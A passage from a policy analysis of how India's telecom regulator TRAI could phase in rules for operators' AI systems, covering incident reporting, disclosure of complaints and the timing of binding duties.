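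The dispute over spam is probably a better guide to what operators will say. They argued that their AI systems use different technical parameters, so the results are hard to combine, and that customers they block by mistake may have to repeat identity checks. The first argument also applies to incident reports, because an operator whose software detects small faults will record more of them than one with cruder software. Comparing totals would therefore penalise the operator with the better system. Thresholds based on the effects on customers would avoid much of this problem.

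TRAI replied in that dispute that warning customers about spam without enforcement did not deter spammers enough. The same reasoning counts against guidelines that carry no penalty.

Vendors and consumer groups would probably disagree about how much to disclose. Vendors could reasonably fear that incident reports would expose their trade secrets or reveal unfixed faults to attackers. Consumer groups could reply that the complaints database belongs to the company people are complaining about, and that customers need to know that software made a decision before they can challenge it. TRAI could address much of both concerns by keeping technical details confidential and publishing the number of complaints, the types of harm and the share that operators resolved.

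### How much to make binding, and when

In September, Lahoti warned against both excessive prescription and waiting until problems surface. TRAI still has to decide which duties to make legally binding first. Incident reporting is the best candidate because it doesn't tie an operator to any technology, it fits within TRAI's power over quality of service, and TRAI needs the reports to decide where more detailed rules would help. Detailed rules on how to classify or supervise a traffic model are riskier, because the networks are changing quickly and a bad rule could outlast the equipment it was written for.

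Even a reporting requirement could come too early. If TRAI issued a direction before it had workable severity criteria, cautious operators would report every small fault, and serious cases would be harder to find. TRAI could first test the criteria with a few operators for six months, perhaps through the regulatory sandboxes that the 2023 Act allows, as Agarwal and Nene suggest. The four large operators could then start reporting under a direction, while small providers had another year to prepare.
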